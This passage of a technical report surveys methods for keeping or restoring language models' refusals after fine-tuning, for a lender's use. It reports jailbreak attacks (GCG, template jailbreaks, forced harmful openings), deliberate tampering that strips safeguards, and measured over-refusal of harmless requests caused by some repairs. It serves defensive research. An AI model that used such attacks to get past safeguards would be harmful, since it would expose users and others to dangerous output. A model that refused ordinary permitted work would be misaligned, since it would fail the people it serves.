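Seth and colleagues found the same weakness more widely. Seven methods (LookAhead, TAR, LISA, SPPFT, AsFT, Surgery and SAP) barely beat unprotected training and did not carry over from one model family to another. Their average refusal rates were 22% or lower. Of the 16 unprotected models in the study, only Llama-3.2-3B trained on code had a refusal rate below 22%, at 13.6%, and the next lowest rate was about 34%. The comparison with unprotected training therefore probably refers to that severe case, since a 22% refusal rate would be worse than no protection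 for any of the other 15 models.

Three of the seven methods did much better in the experiments by Peng and colleagues. On Llama-2-7B, unprotected training led to harmful answers in 52.5% of cases on average. LISA, which alternates between safety data and task data, reduced this to 28.4%, and SPPFT, which freezes the layers most important for safety, reduced it to 24.5%. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which penalizes weight changes that depart from the direction in which safety tuning had moved the model, reduced it to 18.9%.

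Peng and colleagues updated all the weights for three passes, while Seth and colleagues used LoRA for one pass, so a penalty or choice of frozen layers that works in one setup may not work in the other. They also used different judges, and a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. Seth and colleagues ran each method only once, which is enough to distinguish a 22% refusal rate from a 90% one but not to rank the leading methods. A lender would have to test any of these methods on its own model and data and compare the results with an unprotected run.

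## Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A company may discover only after fine-tuning a model that it has lost its refusals, or it may download a model that somebody else trained without protection. In either case, the company can repair the finished model if it can edit the weights. Repair can take little compute because a fine-tuned model usually still recognises harmful requests, so the repair only has to link that recognition to a refusal again. Many repairs take seconds or minutes, but they can also undo some of the skill gained in fine-tuning or make the model refuse legitimate work.

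### Adding a safety vector

The simplest repair adds a safety vector to the weights:

repaired model = fine-tuned model + α × (safety-aligned model − reference model)

Seth and colleagues use the starting model as the reference and a copy of it with extra safety training as the safety-aligned model. Subtracting the reference from the safety-aligned model isolates what the extra training changed, and α sets how much of that change the company adds.

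Suppose one weight mainly affects refusals and another mainly affects a medical task. These weights are 0.50 and 0.20 in the starting model and 0.80 and 0.10 in the safety-aligned one, so the safety vector is (0.30, −0.10). Medical fine-tuning has moved them to 0.35 and 0.60.

| Strength α | Refusal weight | Medical weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no repair) | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
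| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

At α = 0.5, the refusal weight returns to its original value and the medical weight loses an eighth of what it had gained. At α = 1, the refusal weight overshoots its original value and the medical weight loses a quarter of its gain. No single α restores all the weights of a real model, so a company has to try several values and test both refusals and task performance.

RESTA, a method from 2024, instead gets its vector using a reference model that the company has deliberately made unsafe. According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), the company trains a copy of the starting model to give harmful answers, then subtracts that copy's weights from the starting model's.

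Seth and colleagues tried a safety vector on four of their fine-tuned models. They also tried unlearning, which trains the finished model to make harmful answers less probable. The table shows refusal rates averaged over their seven test sets.

| Model and training data | Starting model | After fine-tuning | With safety vector | With unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
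| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 99.1% |

The safety vector took seconds, but it fully restored refusals only after maths training, which had done little damage. It left the other three models 8 to 10 points below their starting models. Unlearning restored more, but it can take hours and needs examples of harmful content to forget and ordinary content to keep. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests when its starting model refused 78% may have begun to refuse legitimate requests too. The team's software can measure over-refusal, but the paper doesn't report it for these repairs. The averages mostly reflect plain requests, not jailbreaks.

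### Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE

A safety vector changes the whole model, including layers that fine-tuning has not harmed. Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE change only the layers where the LoRA update seems to conflict with safety.

Hsu, Lin and Yu (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, call their method a one-line patch to ordinary LoRA. It needs two reference models, the safety-tuned model and the unaligned version from before that tuning, but no data or further training. For each layer, it subtracts the unaligned weights from the aligned ones to get a matrix V, and treats the directions in V as the safety subspace. It then compares the layer's LoRA update, ΔW, with an approximate projection of that update onto the subspace:

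C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖ and ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

If the similarity ρ falls below a threshold, Safe LoRA replaces the update with its projection. For example, if the update is (3, 4) and the safety subspace contains only the first direction, the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.65, the method replaces the update with (3, 0), which removes anything useful the model had learned in the second direction.

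SafeMERGE uses the same test but blends the update with a safe one instead of projecting it. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, therefore need a third model, a LoRA adapter trained on harmful requests with safe answers. They trained candidates on 100 to 2,500 public examples and kept the safest. A company can reuse this adapter for every task. If the safe update in the example is (2, −1) and the task update gets 70% of the weight, the blend is

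0.7 × (3, 4) + 0.3 × (2, −1) = (2.7, 2.5)

This keeps much more of the second direction than projection does. The table shows results after fine-tuning on maths, including the share of harmful answers to plain requests from the DirectHarm test set.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: maths accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers | Qwen-2.5-7B: maths accuracy | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
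| Starting model | 73.8% | 11.3% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 78.2% | 28.3% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| RESTA | 74.2% | 11.9% | 56.3% | 18.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9% | 15.1% | 78.1% | 19.4% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

RESTA removed nearly all the maths that Qwen had learned, while SafeMERGE did not reduce either model's accuracy. How the layers were chosen mattered a great deal. When Djuhera and colleagues chose them by the size of the change instead of its direction, Llama's maths accuracy fell to 42.1%.

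Vishnubhotla and colleagues got weaker results when they tested Safe LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B with several LoRA settings. After maths training, the safest repaired version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5% of requests, but its accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%, close to the starting model's 45.9%. The most accurate repaired version was a much better compromise, with 67.8% accuracy and 3.2% harmful answers. On science questions, however, the most accurate repaired version was less accurate than ordinary LoRA and gave more harmful answers (6.7% compared with 3.6%). On Qwen3-4B, the method improved both maths accuracy and safety.

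The losses on Llama fit the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that the supposed safety directions also carry useful learning. If so, no threshold can completely separate safety from useful learning.

SafeMERGE's main weakness may be over-refusal. Chhabra and colleagues applied it to five downloaded medical, legal and finance models and sent each 1,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. False refusals rose by 11 to 19 percentage points, an increase that a loan officer using such an assistant would soon notice. The team was comparing SafeMERGE with its own method, however, and may have tuned SafeMERGE less carefully.

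### The clinical assistant

Seth and colleagues compared three of these repairs on the clinical assistant they had fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, tuning the strength or threshold of each repair separately.

| Version | Refusals on HarmBench | Refusals on AdvBench | Medical exam accuracy | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
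| Safety vector, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA, α = 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMERGE, threshold 0.95 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

The safety vector recovered about half of the lost HarmBench refusals but lowered medical accuracy by 0.6 points. SafeMERGE did equally well on HarmBench and better on AdvBench, without losing accuracy. Its threshold was well above the 0.6 to 0.8 that Djuhera and colleagues recommend, so it probably changed more layers than they intended. RESTA barely helped on HarmBench and made the model worse on AdvBench and medical accuracy.

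In a separate run, Seth and colleagues added a safety vector at full strength (α = 1). The refusal rate fell to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With the starting model as the reference, the repaired model in this run equals the safety-aligned model plus the medical update. Each change had produced a working model on its own, so the damage must have come from combining them.

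A difference in size between the vectors may be part of the reason. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) combined a vector that taught refusals with one that taught classification. The merged model still refused but had largely lost the classification skill, which the paper traced to the refusal vector being four to five times as large in each layer. If the clinical assistant's vectors had similar proportions, an α of 0.2 would have made the two changes about equally large. The same imbalance could make a loan model lose its learned ability to sort applications.

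The 13.5% refusal rate may not mean that the model started complying with harmful requests. A model this badly damaged may produce nonsense, which AdvBench's phrase-matching counts as a failure to refuse. Seth and colleagues don't specify which test the rate came from.

The successful repairs were also incomplete. After SafeMERGE, the assistant plainly refused the request about a nurse taking controlled drugs instead of repeating its stock sentence, but it did not improve consistently across all 18 requests the team examined this way. These results also do not show whether the repaired assistant resisted jailbreaks. The team published no over-refusal figures for it, although a clinical assistant has to answer many legitimate questions about overdoses and controlled drugs.

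### Patches for a whole family of models

A company that retrains its model every month would have to repeat and retune these repairs each time. SafeGene, from June 2026, and the Safety Direction Adapter, from November 2026, each instead provide a single patch that can be applied to any model fine-tuned from the same starting model.

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, build their patch in three steps:

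1. They slightly weaken the safety of a copy of the starting model, then train a LoRA adapter that makes the copy respond to harmful requests like the original again.
2. They keep the adapter only in layers that react more strongly to harmful requests than to ordinary ones, about 70% of the layers in their best setting.
3. They attach it to a fine-tuned model and use a few safety examples to adjust one number per layer, which sets the patch's strength there.

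The third step matters less than the first two. Leaving every strength at 1 raised the rate of harmful answers by only 1.0 to 1.6 points on one test.

Across five starting models and four tasks, the average attack success rate was 32.2% before fine-tuning, 39.9% after it and 28.4% with the patch. The patch raised average task accuracy from 90.06% to 90.12%, but only because of a single gain of 5.9 points. Accuracy fell in 13 of the 20 combinations, mostly by less than a point. On Qwen2.5-7B, 33.8% of answers were harmful with the patch, compared with 37.8% with SafeMERGE and 40.6% with Safe LoRA.

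The size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main judge put attack success at 42.9% before the patch and 32.5% after it. A second judge, used on a sample of 2,400 responses, found 80 successes (3.3%) before the patch and 11 (0.5%) after it. Both results show that the patch helped, but they differ widely on how dangerous the model was beforehand. The four tasks train models to give very short answers, such as the topic of a news story, which can make automatic judges less reliable. All the test requests were plain, and the team says over-refusal still needs checking.

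Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter needs only the starting model and two sets of prompts. They average the model's internal states over harmful prompts, subtract the average over harmless ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a safety direction v. They then change selected weight matrices by

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

The patch multiplies the component of each matrix's output along v by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.2, a component of 3 becomes 3.6, and the rest of the output stays the same. Finding v for a small model takes one or two minutes on an older graphics processor. A company can remove the patch as easily as attach it.

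They applied it to public models that others had fine-tuned for purposes such as coding, security work and following instructions. The table converts the models' safety and over-refusal scores into shares of harmful answers and false refusals.

| Starting model (number of fine-tuned versions) | Harmful answers: before and after patch | False refusals: before and after patch | General ability: before and after patch |
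|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | 49.1%, 40.7% | 70.0%, 72.1% | 7.3, 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | 35.3%, 31.8% | 73.7%, 75.6% | 22.0, 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | 34.0%, 32.8% | 68.7%, 73.1% | 23.1, 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | 47.3%, 41.7% | 58.9%, 66.5% | 43.0, 40.5 |

The patch made harmful answers less common and false refusals more common in all four families. In the two larger families, false refusals rose by more than harmful answers fell. Han and Takahashi measured general knowledge and reasoning but not accuracy on the tasks the models had been fine-tuned for, so the patch's effect on task accuracy is unknown. The smallest models scored too low on general ability to show a loss.

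Part of the over-refusal came from the choice of harmless prompts, which included exam questions and many prompts that look dangerous. When the team used everyday Alpaca instructions instead, one Llama model's false refusals fell by 1.2 points rather than rising by 4.8, and its safety gain was slightly larger.

The safety tests included ready-made jailbreaks and prompt injections, but no attacks that adapt to the patched model. The scores are also uncertain. All three automatic judges agreed on only 22.4% of the responses, and for the small models, using one judge instead of the majority could turn the measured safety gain into a loss.

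### Steering the model while it runs

Basic steering adds a fixed multiple of a refusal direction r to the model's internal state h at chosen layers:

h′ = h + c r

The number c sets the strength of the steering. The company needs access to the model's internal states, but it can adjust or switch off the steering without producing a new model. The same steering also applies to harmless requests, so a large c can make the model refuse almost anything.

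Han and Takahashi measured this cost when they tested SafetyLock, a steering method, on the eight small Llama models. SafetyLock reduced harmful answers from 49.1% to 43.4% but raised false refusals from 70.0% to 83.8%. In the same test, RESTA reduced harmful answers to 43.3% and slightly reduced false refusals. RESTA did much better here than on the clinical assistant.

Conditional steering tries to avoid false refusals by steering the model only when its internal state resembles that of a harmful request. In tests by Chhabra and colleagues, false refusals of everyday instructions rose by an average of 94 percentage points with ordinary steering and 62 with a conditional method called CAST. Either increase would make a model unfit to deploy, and the team probably steered far too strongly. Seth and colleagues steered the early layers of their credit-risk assistant gently and did not reduce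 the quality of its decisions. A fair comparison would tune each method to produce the same number of false refusals, then compare the number of harmful answers.

### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

SPECTRA, the November 2026 repair that Chhabra and colleagues used on the Gemma finance model, makes a permanent change to the weights that acts like conditional steering. It takes the refusal direction r from the starting model. It also runs harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model to find the directions in which a layer's output is most active, and Π denotes the projection onto those directions. The new weights are

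W′ = W + α r rᵀΠW

For an input x, the layer used to produce h = Wx. It now produces

h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r

The strength of the push depends on the request. If r · Πh is 4 for a harmful request and 0.5 for a harmless one, an α of 0.1 gives pushes of 0.4 and 0.05 along r, so the harmful request gets a push eight times as strong without a separate detector. In practice Π is a fairly loose filter. It kept 2,096 or 3,096 of 4,096 directions for the Llama models, so harmless requests still get some push.

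The starting model's refusal direction worked better than one measured in the fine-tuned model. In a version of the method without Π, the starting model's direction reduced GCG's success rate against a medical Llama model from 31% to 4%, while the fine-tuned model's direction reduced it only to 25%. A company that has lost track of its starting model would therefore get a weaker repair.

The table shows attack success before and after the full repair. GPTFuzz, the one attack not yet described, automatically rewrites known jailbreak templates.

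| Model | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Harmful requests from the model's field | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 medical | 31% to 6% | 8.8% to 0% | 22% to 0% | 28.8% to 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-2 law | 66% to 43% | 15% to 13% | 58% to 0% | 17.0% to 6.5% | −0.8 points |
| Llama-2 finance | 62% to 47% | 7.8% to 7.8% | 28% to 0% | 8.5% to 7.1% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma-2 medical | 36% to 0% | 68.6% to 7.0% | 36% to 0% | 20.0% to 5.4% | +0.3 points |
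| Gemma-2 finance | 66% to 1% | 64.7% to 0% | 8% to 10% | 71.8% to 7.0% | +1.3 points |

These are the strongest jailbreak results for any of the repairs, and the team ran new GCG attacks against the repaired models instead of reusing old attack strings. The repair protected the Gemma models well, but nearly half of the GCG attacks on the law and finance versions of Llama still succeeded. Scores on tests of medical, legal and financial knowledge changed by at most about three points, but the Gemma finance model lost five points on a reading test.

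The general attack results may be too favourable, because the team estimated the refusal direction partly from AdvBench prompts and also used AdvBench to test the repair. Results on requests from each model's own field don't have this problem, and they improved too. The false-refusal result is less informative than it looks, because the team tested ordinary Alpaca instructions rather than harmless requests that look dangerous, and Alpaca also supplied the harmless prompts for estimating the direction.

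SPECTRA strengthens a signal that the layer already produces, so it probably can't make the model refuse requests that it never recognised as harmful, which may include many requests that violate lending law.

### Repaired models and jailbreaks

Most repairs have passed only tests with fixed prompts. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) show that these tests can be misleading. They added a maths skill to several safety-tuned models by merging weights, then tested the models with both plain harmful requests and attacks. Merged versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B looked equally safe on plain requests, with attack success rates of 10% or less, but a full GCG attack succeeded 40% of the time against Qwen and 12% against Llama.

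Much of Qwen's weakness existed before the merge. GCG doubled the attack success rate against the unmodified starting model from 24% to 48%. A repair that perfectly restored the model's original behaviour would also restore this vulnerability, so a company needs to attack the starting model too before blaming fine-tuning or the repair.

Such a test can be inexpensive. Ma and colleagues also tried six public jailbreak templates on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. This attack succeeded more often than GCG on both models, at rates of 66% to 76% against the merged Qwen models and 22% to 24% against the Llama ones. It requires no access to the weights, and a company can run it with the same prompts and judge on the starting, fine-tuned and repaired models.

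## Starting models built to withstand fine-tuning

A developer could make a model's refusals harder to damage before releasing it, which would leave customers with less work to protect and repair them. Researchers have tried changing the safety examples, the pretraining text and the training algorithm, and simulating later fine-tuning during safety tuning.

A method can prevent accidental damage to refusals and still fail to stop someone from removing them deliberately. The lender weakens refusals by accident and would gladly follow instructions for avoiding it. Somebody who wants a model without safeguards trains it on harmful answers and keeps changing the settings until the refusals are gone. Much of the research concerns deliberate removal, so the failures it reports may matter less to the lender than they seem to, and the successes may not carry over to training on harmless data.

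### Safety examples unlike the customer's data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that refusals don't last as long when the developer's safety examples resemble the customer's data. They suggest that refusals learned from a narrow range of examples break down more easily when later training covers the same range.

To measure similarity, they run every example through a chat model that has had no safety tuning and record its internal state at the last token of the answer. For two examples with states a and b, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

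similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Each safety example's score is its average similarity to the customer's examples. Suppose a safety example has the state (3, 4) and the customer's two examples have the states (4, 3) and (4, −3). The similarities are 24/25 = 0.96 and 0/25 = 0, so the score is 0.48.

Developers rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues safety-tuned four models themselves, using refusals that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written for 7,774 harmful prompts. For each later task, they tuned one copy of each model on the 5,000 refusals most similar to the task data and another on the 5,000 least similar. They then fine-tuned both copies on Alpaca or on dialogue summaries. The table shows the share of harmful answers to plain requests, with the copy tuned on similar refusals first in each pair.

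| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.0%, 6.7% | 44.7%, 39.7% | 39.0%, 35.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 16.7%, 10.3% | 52.8%, 48.7% | 80.3%, 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.3%, 23.3% | 76.0%, 68.0% | 81.7%, 76.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.7%, 10.3% | 65.7%, 62.3% | 64.7%, 58.3% |

The copy tuned on dissimilar refusals was safer after fine-tuning in all eight comparisons, and again in all eight when the team used only 1,000 refusals. The paper's headline figure, a 10.3-point gap for Llama-2-13B after fine-tuning on summaries, is the largest in the table.

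It is less clear that these refusals were more durable. In three of the four models, the copy tuned on dissimilar refusals was already 5 to 9 points safer before fine-tuning, and the gap afterwards was about the same size. The two Llama-2-7B copies were the only pair that started almost level and then diverged. The comparison is rough because the starting figures are averages over four later tasks, but much of the benefit may simply come from better safety tuning.

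Other choices mattered more. When Llama-2-13B was trained on all 7,774 refusals, it gave harmful answers to 53.3% of requests after fine-tuning on summaries, compared with 70.0% when it was trained on only the 5,000 least similar ones. Adding safety examples to the customer's data helped even more. When these made up 3% of the summary data, the two Llama-2-7B copies gave harmful answers to only 4.3% and 2.0% of requests.

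A lender could easily compare its files with the developer's safety data, because the calculation takes one pass through a model for each example, but it doesn't have the safety data. Hsiung and colleagues advise developers to keep those data secret, since an attacker could use them to build the most damaging training set, but secrecy also stops honest customers from checking. The researchers propose that fine-tuning services make the comparison and give each customer the model whose safety data least resemble the customer's files.

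In compliance work, the safety examples most similar to loan files would probably be those about unfair lending. A developer that followed this advice and left them out would remove the refusals the lender most needs. The study tested only general harmful requests, so it can't show whether leaving those examples out is worthwhile.

Similarity among the customer's own training examples may be a more practical warning sign. Hsiung and colleagues picked 100 harmless Alpaca examples with answers in list form, such as three tips for staying healthy. Training on them raised the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B, safety-tuned on the full set, from 3.3% to 69.7%. Training on 52,000 varied Alpaca examples raised it only to 32.3%. The two runs used different batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data, so uniformity may not explain the whole difference. Still, a lender's data could carry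 this risk, because its past decisions probably all follow one template.

### Safety checks learned in pretraining

Before safety tuning, a model learns to predict ordinary text in a stage called pretraining. Developers can remove harmful documents from the training data at this stage, but the model may still derive harmful answers from harmless facts.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested data filtering on a small model in a world of invented drugs. The model could tell a patient that drug B causes heart failure, since people need to know about side effects, but had to refuse to say which drug causes heart failure. The team removed every training text that went from a harmful outcome to the drug that causes it. After benign fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2% of the forbidden questions, because it could reverse what it had learned. Removing every mention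 of harmful outcomes brought that share close to zero but lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Their alternative, safety reflection, keeps the harmless facts and teaches the model to check its own text. A small policy classifier reads the pretraining documents in segments of up to about 100 words and adds a verdict after each segment, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. The document ends after an unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. Safety tuning then uses answers in the same format, starting with a verdict on the request. In the invented world, this cut forbidden answers to 2.2% after fine-tuning and kept accuracy at 75.0%.

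Li and colleagues also pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real text. After they fine-tuned it on school maths, it gave almost no harmful answers to plain harmful requests, but it had two aids. They had mixed about 30 examples from its own safety tuning into the maths data, and they began every answer with the token that opens a verdict, which prompts the model to check the request. Without either aid, the rate of harmful answers was 20.75%. The team removed both aids together, so it is unclear which one helped more.

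They describe this as a failure for open-weight models because the developer can't make customers use either aid. That is true of an attacker, but an honest lender could use both with almost no extra work if the developer published 30 suitable examples and the right chat format. When the team trained the model on harmful answers instead, the rate was 7.0% with the aids and 79.5% without them.

The lender might not need to pretrain with verdicts either, which is the expensive part of the method. A model that learned to write verdicts only during safety tuning also withstood benign fine-tuning. Pretraining with verdicts clearly helped against malicious fine-tuning, and it also helped against jailbreaks. The table shows how often two attacks obtained a harmful answer before any further fine-tuning. In the second, the researchers wrote the first few characters of a harmful answer themselves.

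| Where the model learned to write verdicts | GCG | Forced harmful opening |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 21.2% | 64.2% |
| Safety tuning only | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Pretraining and safety tuning | 2.9% | 7.5% |

The team did not repeat these attacks after the maths training, so the results don't show whether a fine-tuned model would still resist them. General ability hardly changed, and the model was slightly more helpful than the ordinary one on 300 everyday instructions, though such instructions rarely expose over-refusal. The largest model in the study had only four billion weights. For a lender, the main limit may be that the verdicts came from a classifier for general harms. A model trained on those verdicts might well label a religiously biased loan rejection "Safe".

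### Safety training that tolerates small changes

Refusals might last longer if safety tuning ended in a flat region, where small changes to the weights have little effect. ASAM looks for such regions during a customer's training. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses zeroth-order optimisation to look for them at the end of the developer's safety tuning.

Ordinary training calculates the slope of the loss directly. A zeroth-order method only measures the loss, at two points on either side of the current weights θ. It picks a random direction v and a small distance β, and estimates the slope as

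[f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v

Averaged over many directions, these steps reduce the average loss in the neighbourhood of θ, which is approximately

f(θ) + (β²/2) × total curvature

Suppose two versions of a model have the same safety loss, but one has a total curvature of 400 and the other 40. With β = 0.1, the second term is 2.0 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the method favors the flatter version. Estimates from random directions are noisy, and training a whole model this way would take far too long. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 100 ordinary steps of safety training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, followed by only ten zeroth-order steps. The zeroth-order steps added 13% to the training time and needed about a third of the memory.

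They tested the result by adding random noise and by quantisation, which stores numbers less precisely so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. Quantisation matters to a lender in its own right. Storing the original model's weights in four bits raised its rate of harmful answers from 10.7% to 21.0%. After the ordinary safety training, the quantised model's rate was 9.0%, and the ten extra steps lowered it to 6.7%. These percentages fit a test of 300 prompts, in which case the last drop is from 27 harmful answers to 20 and could be chance. The extra steps helped more than another ten steps of ordinary training did, but most of the gains were small. The basic version of the method changed none of the three attack success rates when strong random noise was added to the weights, although this is the kind of disturbance the method is supposed to prepare for.

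The team did not fine-tune the refined models on a new task, and there is reason to doubt that the benefit would carry over. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that random weight changes did hardly any harm compared with fine-tuning changes of the same size, so a model can tolerate random noise while remaining fragile in the directions fine-tuning moves its weights.

### Stronger refusals at release

A developer can also make the model harder to manipulate and hope that enough of the improvement survives fine-tuning. Scale AI did this with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, whose risk score fell while its over-refusal score rose. Both scores come from FORTRESS, Scale AI's own test, which has 500 dangerous prompts, often disguised, and 500 harmless ones that resemble them.

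The first stage was supervised training on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts. When the model reasoned before each answer, this training cut the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Further training on synthetic tasks and preference pairs lowered the score to 15.3, but the model then refused about 22 more of the 500 harmless prompts than it had originally. A lender whose staff often ask about forged payslips might therefore prefer the model from the first stage. The model showed no loss of ability on a graduate-level science test.

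All of these scores are for the model as it left Scale AI. The company reports no FORTRESS result for a version that a customer has trained further, so the scores show a better starting point but not yet that the gain survives further training.

With reasoning switched off, the trained model's risk score was 38.1, two and a half times as high as with reasoning on. A lender that trains the model on files labelled only "approve" or "reject" may teach it to answer without reasoning, and many companies switch reasoning off to save money. Either choice could reduce robustness by more than the extra safety training added.

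### Simulating later fine-tuning

TAR and Booster train a model against a simulation of what somebody might do to it after release. Booster uses two losses. The safety loss is low when the model refuses properly, and the harmful loss is low when the model is good at producing harmful answers. At each step, the program works out what the weights w would become after one step of harmful training, w′, and minimises

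safety loss(w) + λ × [harmful loss(w) − harmful loss(w′)]

The bracket measures how much one step by an attacker would lower the harmful loss. A drop from 3.0 to 2.2 would give a penalty of 0.8λ, while a drop from 3.0 to 2.9 would give only 0.1λ. Booster therefore pushes the model towards weights from which harmful training makes slow progress.

TAR simulates longer runs of harmful training and judges the model by its safety at the end of them. In outline, it minimises

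loss on ordinary tasks + λ × safety loss after the simulated training

The first term is there because a model that had forgotten everything would also be hard to misuse. Both methods assume that an attacker will train the model in roughly the way they simulated. They also simulate harmful training, whereas fine-tuning on loan files changes the weights in a different way. Vaccine, which also prepares a model before release, has produced conflicting results on harmless data.

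Developers of such defences had mostly tested them in different ways, so nobody could compare them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same tests, including five that developers of defences had already hardened and released. For most kinds of later training, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that gave the highest harm score (on StrongREJECT, from 0 to 1) without lowering the model's general knowledge score by more than 10%. Someone trying to remove the safeguards could raise every model's harm score above 0.74. In preliminary tests, safeguards were about as easy to remove from models with 32 and 70 billion weights as from smaller ones.

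The team also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three starting models. On the two safety-tuned starting models, four of the defences, including Booster, left the average score after deliberate tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. On the Llama models, two more defences cut the score on a hard knowledge test from around 40% to below 10%, yet most of the harmfulness remained.

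Booster's results show why a single test isn't enough. When TamperBench first checked that its version of Booster worked, the defense cut the score after one run of harmful training from 0.18 to 0.03. It failed once TamperBench searched for better attack settings, as a determined attacker would.

The benign results are more relevant to the lender. After fine-tuning on 1,350 harmless passages from books, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 on average, and a version trained with CRL scored 0.26. CRL groups the model's internal states for harmful requests closely together so that it can't easily answer them in detail. After deliberate tampering, both versions scored 0.85. CRL therefore seems to reduce accidental damage but not damage from deliberate tampering.

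That is one comparison on one model, and two of CRL's inventors also worked on TamperBench. The 0.35 probably also overstates what a lender would see, because it comes from the most harmful of many settings, while a lender would choose settings for accuracy on loans. Passages from books also have little in common with loan decisions.

Of the rebuilt defences, RSN-Tune is the one aimed specifically at benign fine-tuning. It finds neurons that respond to harmful requests, leaves out those that general tasks also need, and trains the remaining ones on refusals. Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that it reduced harm after benign fine-tuning, using either their own version or the original code.

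Simulated training may still help when a company's data contain a few unnoticed harmful examples. The team ran a milder test with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned the defences' settings for it. Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on an untuned Llama model. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the same settings, the defences left scores of at least 0.82 after full-strength harmful training.

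This kind of protection can reduce a model's performance. The TAR model that its inventors released scored 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but even with lenient marking the model scored only 24%. Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the same test by eight points, even after tuning. A lender using such a model would get worse performance on every loan file, mainly to protect against an attack it does not intend to carry out.

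### Choosing a starting model

A developer's published safety score is a poor guide to how safe the model will be after fine-tuning. In tests by Seth and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B refused more harmful requests than Qwen3-4B before training on code, but far fewer afterwards.

A claim of tamper resistance isn't enough either, since it usually refers to deliberate removal of safeguards. The lender should ask for results after benign fine-tuning, preferably on short, uniform records like its own, and ask how much the protection reduced the model's general ability. It can also ask whether the developer publishes some of its safety-tuning examples along with the exact chat format. These may help more than an elaborate defence, because mixing in a few such examples helped keep the reflection model safe.

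A fine-tuning service has an advantage because the developer holds the safety data. The developer can add safety examples to each customer's files, control the prompt format and pick the starting model whose safety is least likely to degrade. The lender would have to ask whether the service does any of this.

The most reliable way to compare candidates is to fine-tune two or three on the full set of loan files and run the same jailbreaks on each before and after. The trial should also include fair-lending prompts, because a model can retain only the refusals its developer trained into it, as Scale AI did for unlawful profiling.

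## The full cost of an adapted model, and alternatives to fine-tuning

Computing is the smallest part of the cost of a fine-tuned model. Most of the money pays for people to check the training data, write tests and read the model's answers. A company that uses a model without changing its weights avoids some of that work but still has to test the finished system.

### The price of a training run

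Scale AI published an actual bill for teaching Nemotron 3.5 Bolt to decline unlawful profiling. The training took 27 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one graphics processor, and cost about $186:

$186 / 27 ≈ $6.89 per GPU-hour

This covers only the computing. If each of the company's 260 profiling requests and 260 lawful counterparts took ten minutes to write and staff cost $100 an hour, writing them cost about $8,700, more than 40 times the computing cost of the training. According to Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), the company's other rounds of safety training also needed little computing power.

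Developers' fine-tuning services typically charge by the token instead. If the lender has 4,000 loan files of 500 tokens each and trains for three passes, it pays for 6 million tokens. Even at an assumed price of $25 per million, the run would cost only $150. The provider may screen the files first, but data that pass can still weaken the model's refusals.

### A worked budget for the lender

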